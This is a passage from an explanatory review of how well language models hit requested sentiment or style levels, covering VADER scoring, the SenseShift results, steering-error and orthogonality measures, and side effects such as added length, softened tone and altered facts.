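The researchers scored the new sentences with VADER, the word-list program that Braun and colleagues used on summaries. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built the list by having ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 to 4. They kept about 7,500, leaving out those whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely. "Okay" is rated 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

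VADER adjusts the ratings of the listed words in a sentence by five rules, then adds them up. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen the sentiment. Words like "extremely" strengthen the word they modify, and words like "marginally" weaken it. A negation shortly before a word reverses its sentiment. If the sentence contains "but", VADER halves the weight of the part before it and increases the weight of the part after it by 50%.

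The total, $x$, can be any size, so VADER converts it to a score between −1 and 1. *Event-driven timeseries analysis and the comparison of public reactions on COVID-19* (2021), which used VADER on tweets, gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + \alpha}}$$

VADER's code sets $\alpha$ to 15, which leads to scores like these:

| Sentiment words in the sentence | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
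| good | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| very good | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| great | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| great, great, good | 8.1 | 0.90 |

VADER gives "The food was great" only 0.62, though many people would call it very positive. The word scores in a sentence must add up to about 8 for it to reach 0.9, and no total gives exactly 1. A sentence with no words from VADER's list scores 0, even if it reports very bad news.

On tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.88 with the average rating of 20 people, about as well as a single person's ratings did. The SenseShift researchers acknowledge that VADER is poor at detecting implied sentiment, which is more common in stories than in tweets. They chose it because it is fast and always gives the same sentence the same score.

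### The right direction and the right degree

The researchers reported three measures. The mean absolute error is the average distance between a new sentence's score and its target. Accuracy is the share of sentences in the right category, with scores from −0.2 to 0.2 counting as neutral. The correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against the targets.

Suppose a model receives four targets and produces these results:

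| Target | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Every sentence is in the right category, so accuracy is 100%, and the correlation is above 0.99. But the mean error is 0.475, because the model answered a request for the most positive sentence possible with a mildly positive one. The slope of the line would show the problem, since it is about 0.4 here and would be 1 for a model that does exactly what the user asks. A constant shift also leaves the correlation unchanged. If every result were 0.3 higher, neither negative target would produce a negative sentence, but the correlation would be the same.

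These measures also need a baseline. SenseShift uses 21 possible targets, in steps of 0.1. If all were equally common, a model that always wrote a sentence scoring 0 would have a mean error of 0.52, and one that always wrote a positive sentence would have an accuracy of 38%.

### Results for the prompted models

| Model | Stories: error | Accuracy | Correlation | Reviews: error | Accuracy | Correlation |
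|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 37% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 37% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 41% | 0.25 | 0.51 | 38% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 44% | 0.34 | 0.49 | 41% | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 55% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 50% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.44 | 54% | 0.53 | 0.42 | 49% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.31 | 64% | 0.75 | 0.34 | 59% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.32 | 65% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 58% | 0.66 |
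| gpt-oss 120B | 0.30 | 66% | 0.79 | 0.31 | 64% | 0.74 |
| SenseShift (trained) | 0.20 | 78% | 0.79 | 0.26 | 69% | 0.71 |

The two smallest models were about as accurate as a model that ignored the target would be. Activation steering on models of this size did no better, with errors of 0.53 to 0.56, even though the researchers scaled the strength of the steering vector to the target.

Larger models generally did better, and within each family the larger model did better on every measure, but the gains shrank at the top. The 120B version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss is six times the size of the 20B version, but its error on stories was only 0.01 lower, which could be chance. Other factors also matter, since Gemma 2 9B did far better than the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. The three best prompted models can reason before they answer, which may have helped as much as their size did. The test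 included none of the leading models of 2026, and the researchers expect that stronger models might narrow the gap to SenseShift.

SenseShift has only 395 million parameters. It learned to fill in blanked-out words in texts where a marker before each sentence gives that sentence's VADER score. A user can therefore change the marker, blank out the sentence and have the model write a new one. On stories, SenseShift's correlation was the same as that of gpt-oss 120B, but its error was a third lower.

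### Asking for "very positive"

People usually express degree with words such as "very". In a small additional test, SenseShift had GPT-4o-mini write stories with positive, negative or neutral endings, with and without "very" in the request, and scored the endings with VADER. Adding "very" made little difference. The endings were more positive than requested, even when the request was for negative ones, and their scores rarely came close to −1 or 1, the ends of VADER's scale.

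VADER may explain part of the first result. Changing "good" to "very good" raises its score only from 0.44 to 0.49. Hutto and Gilbert based this small increase on human ratings, in which adding a word like "extremely" to a tweet raised the strength of its sentiment by about 0.3 on a four-point scale. A very sad ending may also differ from a sad one in what happens, which a list of words can easily miss. This could also explain some of the positive drift, because a story can end badly in gentle language.

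A user can also ask for a stronger emotion, such as "furious" instead of "angry", but the stronger word does not always have a lower number on a sentiment scale. *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content* (Choudhury, Kumar and Martin, 2025) bases its prompts on ratings that give "angry" a pleasantness of −5 and "furious" −4. "Furious" is stronger only in energy and in the feeling of being in control. "Joyful" and "content" both have a pleasantness of 4, although few people would consider them equally intense. A single number for sentiment therefore leaves out part of what people mean by degree.

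### How much of the error comes from the scale

SenseShift was trained on texts labeled by VADER, which also scored its output. For the prompted models, the prompts defined only the two ends of the scale. If a prompted model answered a request for 0.9 with "The food was great", it would have an error of 0.28 only because it had not been given VADER's way of calculating scores.

Training on VADER's scores reduced Gemma 2 2B's error on stories from 0.56 with prompting alone to 0.43 when the target was written as an ordinary number, and to 0.21 when it was written with SenseShift's markers. SenseShift's own error was 0.20, so most of its advantage over a small prompted model seems to come from the training and the markers, and little from its design.

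SenseShift's results on kinds of text it wasn't trained on are a fairer comparison, because the prompted models had no special training on either kind. When SenseShift was trained on reviews and rewrote stories, its error was 0.34, slightly worse than the 0.30 to 0.32 of the three best prompted models. When it was trained on stories and rewrote reviews, its error was 0.15, about half that of the best prompted model.

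Surprisingly, training on stories worked better for reviews than training on reviews did. This may be because the stories, which older OpenAI models wrote in simple language, taught SenseShift to use plain emotional words that VADER counts. When the researchers used the story-trained model to make one hotel review more negative, it added "Poor people have to suffer in this bad place." The sentence has many negative words, but it doesn't suit a review of a hotel that lacked a microwave.

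An undefined scale can cause two kinds of error. A model may consistently ask too little or too much of its sentences, or the scores may scatter because the model chooses words for their meaning and VADER counts only some of them. The correlation helps to separate the two. If someone corrected the scores with the best possible straight line, the remaining root-mean-square error would be

$$\sigma_t \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

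where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the targets and $r$ is the correlation. For evenly spread targets, $\sigma_t$ is about 0.61, so a correlation of 0.79 leaves an error of 0.37. If the errors follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 0.29, and gpt-oss 120B already had 0.30. On these assumptions, stretching or shifting its scores would hardly help, and nearly all of its error was scatter. SenseShift could have the same correlation and a mean error of 0.20 if most of its sentences came very close to the target and a few missed badly.

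The errors of gpt-oss 120B were largest for strongly negative targets and fell steadily as the targets became more positive. This also suggests that the model did not simply understate all sentiment, which would have produced large errors at both ends of the scale. At the extremes it did slightly better than SenseShift, which had seen few strongly negative sentences in training, as only 0.3% of the training stories were negative overall.

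The available results can't show how much of the scatter a reader would notice. Eight people compared SenseShift's sentences with those of the trained Gemma model on 100 texts. They judged SenseShift closer to the target sentiment in 31% and Gemma closer in 28%, with both satisfactory in another 28% and neither in 12%. The comparison did not include a prompted model, so there is no evidence from human judges that SenseShift follows a requested degree of sentiment better than prompting does.

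### Tests with examples and human ratings

A fairer test would define the scale in the prompt, for example with ten sentences and their VADER scores. It would also have people who don't know the target rate the degree of sentiment in sentences from both prompted and trained models. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have some of these features, but none has all of them.

Before running their long conversations between characters, Fazzi and colleagues prompted 12 open models with and without sample sentences that expressed the requested state. They described sentiment in five steps, from "very negative" to "very positive". With samples, the correlation between requested and measured sentiment rose in nine models, for example from 0.53 to 0.71 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but it fell from 0.29 to −0.03 for Phi 3.5. The overall difference, which also took the energy of the replies into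 account, was not significant. The samples illustrated only the requested state, so they did not show the models how the five steps differ. The replies were also generally more positive than requested, which a correlation does not measure.

Choudhury and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 write sentences expressing 18 emotions. Some prompts named the emotion, while others described its pleasantness, energy and control, either in words such as "very high" or in numbers from −5 to 5. When the prompt used a scale, the researchers first had the model explain the scale, then gave it examples. People then rated from 1 to 5 how well each sentence conveyed the emotion. With GPT-4, naming the emotion worked significantly better than giving numbers, and with Llama, the scale in words worked significantly better than the scale in numbers. So even with an explanation and examples, numbers were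 less effective than words. But the raters saw the emotion in the same form as the model had, so they may have had trouble interpreting the numbers too. The ratings also don't show whether a low-rated sentence expressed too little of the emotion or the wrong one.

Other tests of numerical requests measured only part of the result. Ishikawa and Yoshino always requested full intensity and scored only the kind of emotion. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) requested five levels of attributes such as humor but scored only whether the outputs were in the right order. A model can get a perfect score on this test even if the five levels barely differ in its outputs.

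In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the slope between requested and rated levels for writing preferences such as formality. With requests like "2/7" in the prompt, Qwen3 8B had an average slope of 0.32, so moving from the lowest to the highest setting changed a language model's rating of the text by about 2 points out of a possible 6. The rating model agreed only moderately with human raters.

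For sentiment, Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, found a slope of 0.26 and a correlation of 0.94, much like the made-up example of four targets. Requests for 1 produced an average of about 0.19. However, they had trained their model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer whichever of its own replies came closer to a requested number, so the result does not come from prompting alone. They attribute the shortfall to a lack of strong replies to learn from, since even the most extreme reply in each set averaged only about 0.22 away from neutral. Training on more extreme targets, with more, and more varied, replies, raised the slope to 0.40.

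The scale may again be part of the problem. Kim and Khalid's scoring program was trained on mostly neutral texts, in which they treat a score of about 0.5 as strong, so it may rarely give a score near 1. But the model also fell short of targets within the usual range. In one example, the reply scored 0.27 against a target of 0.50. Kim and Khalid used no human raters, so it is unknown how large a shortfall a reader would notice.

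A user who needs a certain degree can partly correct for a consistent shortfall. If requests for 0.8 tend to produce sentences that readers place at 0.5, the user can request 0.8 when aiming for 0.5. This does not reduce scatter, and it can't produce a sentence stronger than the strongest the model will write. To reduce scatter, the user could generate several versions and keep the one scored closest to the target, as Suzgun and colleagues did for rewrites, but the result would depend on how accurate the scorer is.

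## What else changes when one attribute is requested

A model that makes a text more positive may also make it longer, less formal or less accurate. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to change reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, but not sentiment, so the results apply to sentiment only by analogy. The results are still useful here because the study scored requested and unrequested changes on the same scale, which tests of sentiment prompts rarely do.

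### A request as a move between two points

Chang and colleagues scored every text from 0 to 1 on each of four attributes, so each text is a point in a four-dimensional space. They set the scales with 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and recaps of television episodes. For reading difficulty, for example, 0 stands for US school grade 2.8 and 1 for grade 12.9.

Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the point the user wants to reach and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance between the rewrite and the goal:

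$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

The gap $z^* - \hat z$ has one part along the line from the original to the goal, $e_\parallel$, and another at right angles to it, $e_\perp$. A model that goes too far or not far enough produces the first, and a model that drifts in other directions produces the second. Chang and colleagues divide $e_\parallel$ by the length of the requested move and $e_\perp$ by the length of the actual move:

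$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

Orthogonality is their measure of side effects. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.3 for formality. The user wants to raise its reading difficulty to 0.7 without changing its formality, but the rewrite scores 0.6 on both. It falls 0.1 short in reading difficulty and is 0.3 more formal than the user wanted.

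| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | √(0.1² + 0.3²) | 0.32 |
| Miscalibration | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Orthogonality | 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) | 0.71 |

A user asked a model to raise a text from a grade 5.8 reading level to grade 9.9. The model raised it to 8.9 and also made it more formal, which the user had not requested.

Orthogonality depends only on the direction of the move. A rewrite at (0.4, 0.4) would also score 0.71, although it strays by only 0.1. The measure is also broader than the usual idea of a side effect, because it counts changes to the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality and only difficulty increases, the orthogonality is again 0.71, even though everything the user wanted to keep stayed the same.

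### How far the models strayed

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Every request named three of the four attributes, and the fourth had to stay the same. The prompt said "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. Because these words are vague, the researchers sorted goals and results into the same ranges before computing errors.

The tests covered OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.1, along with Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, all from 2025 or earlier. The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for results picked at random. The large models clearly responded to the requests but fell well short of the goals. If all of Llama's error were in reading difficulty, it would amount to more than four school grades.

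Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. They were not much better at changing only what the user asked for. Llama 3.3 had the lowest median orthogonality of the Llama models, at 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved about as far away from the requested direction as along it. That is only moderately lower than the median of about 0.91 expected from random moves in four dimensions.

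### Attributes that move together

When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 tended to raise both. As a result, the median steering error was higher when the user wanted difficulty and formality to change in opposite directions (0.535) than when the user wanted them to change in the same direction (0.404). GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test had the same weakness.

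The formula for reading difficulty, called the Flesch-Kincaid grade, helps to explain the link:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

In one example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was asked to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. It changed the opening, "well this happened last night", to "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". Over the whole text, the average word grew from 1.1 syllables to 1.7, which raises the reading level by 7.1 grades. The sentences stayed at about 22 words. Halving their length would have lowered the level by only 4.3 grades, so the model also needed shorter words to make the post easier to read.

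The study measures formality by counting parts of speech, so a text can score as formal without long words. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. "The dog is at the gate of the farm" would score about 89 out of 100 for formality and about grade 0 for difficulty. The two attributes can therefore be separated, but few readers would call that sentence formal. When Llama 3.1 8B judged which of two versions was more formal, it agreed with the measure 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the models' apparent errors may come from using such crude measures.

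Texts that are hard to read are often formal too, and a model could have learned this link from its training data. A preliminary analysis of an 8-billion-parameter model suggests that it also introduces links of its own. Chang and colleagues compared the correlations between attributes in the source texts with those that remained in the model's rewrites after controlling for the source text and the request, and found that many had changed sign.

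The study assumes that every goal is reachable, although even a skilled writer might be unable to achieve some combinations. Still, better rewrites were often possible. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, choosing the best of 128 outputs cut the 8-billion-parameter model's mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.210. Further training cut it to 0.119, but side effects remained.

### What different prompts achieved

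Chang and colleagues compared several ways of writing the request, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Prompt | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| Vague | Make the text "higher-quality", or something similar |
| Direct | Change the named attributes, for example to make the text longer and more formal |
| Detailed instructions | Make specific edits, such as joining short sentences or using fewer contractions |
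| Scale | Change the attributes by amounts on a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Propose and discuss some edits before writing the new version |
| Prohibition | Change nothing else, even if the result sounds awkward |

The standard prompt combined the direct request with the prohibition and had a median miscalibration of 0.667. Removing the prohibition and adding detailed instructions lowered it to 0.444, about what the 70-billion-parameter model achieved with the standard prompt. Step-by-step reasoning also tended to help, and the researchers describe the numerical scale as a minor improvement.

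The paper describes the gains from prompting as marginal. That is fair for side effects, since orthogonality stayed high with every prompt, but it understates the reduction in miscalibration. The prompts were tested only on a small model, and a larger one might make better use of detailed instructions.

Telling the model to change nothing else reduced side effects somewhat, but it also made the model change the text too little. In the simpler test, which also included this instruction, the model returned the source text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests. Its mean miscalibration was 0.986, where a model that never changes anything scores 1. An exact copy has no side effects, so a low orthogonality score can be as misleading as a high BLEU score.

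### Length, formality and reading ease

The same method would work for sentiment if researchers added it as a fifth attribute and included a paraphrase control like the one Reif and colleagues used. The available studies measure only a few side effects at a time, and many of them test requests for an emotion or a friendly manner rather than for positive sentiment.

Length is one of the more likely things to change. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, prompted GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B with one of twelve style words, including "outgoing" and "engaging", and compared each reply with one written without the style word. The styled reply was longer in 71.5% of comparisons for "outgoing" and 74.6% for "engaging", where 50% would mean no effect. Both words are close in meaning to "enthusiastic", so asking for an enthusiastic reply would probably make it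 longer too.

Extra length can also distort sentiment scores. In VADER, a second "good" raises a text's score from 0.44 to 0.70, so a longer reply can score as more positive even if each sentence is no warmer.

Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) report in *Prompt Sentiment* that positively worded prompts produced essays and blog posts 8.1% longer than neutral prompts did, while negative wording made them 17.6% shorter. This is weak evidence about steering. They changed the sentiment of the question without requesting any sentiment in the answer, and a negative prompt such as "Why are 2024 policies failing?" also asks for different content than a neutral question about policy. They describe their method only briefly, and the models they tested were already old in 2025.

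Asking a model to change a text's formality can also change its sentiment. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) had GPT-4o change the formality of texts and found cases of softened sentiment in every domain it tested. It attributes this to formal language favoring politeness and distance over emotionally charged words. A customer who asks a model to make a complaint more formal may therefore get a milder one.

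A request for stronger sentiment won't necessarily make a text less formal, because side effects can differ depending on which attribute the prompt requests. In tests by Cho and colleagues, a language model judged replies to be less empathetic when the prompt asked for impartiality, but slightly more impartial when the prompt asked for empathy.

Sahler and Jentzsch measured side effects of requesting an emotion. With their best zero-shot prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo's answers became easier to read, with a reading-ease score of 0.736 compared with 0.623 for ordinary answers. The best few-shot prompt had nearly the same effect, at 0.733. Examples that contained emojis and hashtags also gave the model's answers a similar, unwanted online style.

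### Changes to the facts

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) provide the most direct test of whether a sentiment request alters facts, in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They had a language model rewrite news articles with positive, negative or neutral sentiment and told it not to change any facts. An expert compared 30 rewrites with their originals, ten for each sentiment. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only seven of the negative ones did.

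Most of the failures in the negative rewrites were altered quotations. Quotations are easy to alter by mistake because they often contain much of an article's sentiment, but any change misreports what the person said. The neutral rewrites are a rough control, and they suggest that rewriting alone need not introduce factual errors. With only ten articles in each group, however, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

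Answering a question leaves fewer facts to distort than rewriting an article does. In the experiment by Sahler and Jentzsch, correctness on factual questions fell from 100% to 97.5% with the best zero-shot prompt, or six wrong answers out of 240. In these cases, the model expressed the emotion by failing to answer. It once said it was sad because it didn't know the chemical formula for table salt, a reply that would be a success if scored only on sentiment.

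*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether asking for warmth makes answers less accurate. Warmth differs from positive sentiment, since a warm reply can be sad, but both affect the tone of an answer more than its subject. The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-4o-mini, then Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt | Math | Trivia | Medical reasoning |
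|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, without emotional language | 91.5% / 39.0% | 73.2% / 66.4% | 60.9% / 43.4% |
| Deeply compassionate | 86.1% / 39.0% | 72.0% / 70.2% | 62.1% / 33.7% |
| Like the user's closest friend | 84.6% / 64.6% | 62.0% / 69.2% | 63.3% / 21.7% |
| Warm only on emotional topics | 90.4% / 35.6% | 74.6% / 69.6% | 61.9% / 46.0% |

GPT-4o-mini got worse at math as the prompts got warmer, and with 1,319 questions the drop is well beyond chance. Llama got much better at math with the closest-friend prompt, but its medical accuracy halved. The researchers suggest that this long, detailed prompt happened to help Llama organize its reasoning.

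Two requests for a similar tone can have quite different side effects, and the amount of warmth can't explain all of these changes. GPT-4o-mini's answers to counseling questions were more empathetic with the compassionate prompt than with the closest-friend prompt, yet only the closest-friend prompt clearly hurt its trivia score. That prompt also asked for a casual, chatty style, and the trivia test required an exact match, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of their wording.

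The closest-friend prompt comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which found that models trained to be warmer became less accurate. When Shi and colleagues trained models on ordinary conversations without adding warmth, accuracy fell about as much. Much of the loss may therefore come from the training data rather than the tone.

### Asking for a second quality by name

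If requesting one quality weakens another, the user can ask for both. Cho and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Please be engaging and impartial". When the prompt asked Qwen3 only to be engaging, its replies to everyday messages seemed more impartial than ordinary replies in 30% of comparisons. Asking for both raised this to 48%, close to the 50% that would mean no effect on impartiality, and the replies remained just as engaging.

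Other pairs were harder to combine. Llama's replies were more concise than ordinary ones in 81% of comparisons when the prompt asked for concision, but in only 48% when it also asked for expertise. Sometimes a second request more than restored a quality that the first had reduced. Asking Llama to be efficient made its replies less helpful, but asking it to be efficient and helpful made them seem more helpful than ordinary replies 95% of the time.

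Limits on tone can also go too far and reduce empathy where it is appropriate. The prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics and told GPT-4o-mini not to add unnecessary warmth to factual answers protected the model's accuracy in math and trivia. But on counseling questions, the model scored 3.35 out of 5 for empathy, below the 3.67 it scored when the prompt banned emotional language altogether.
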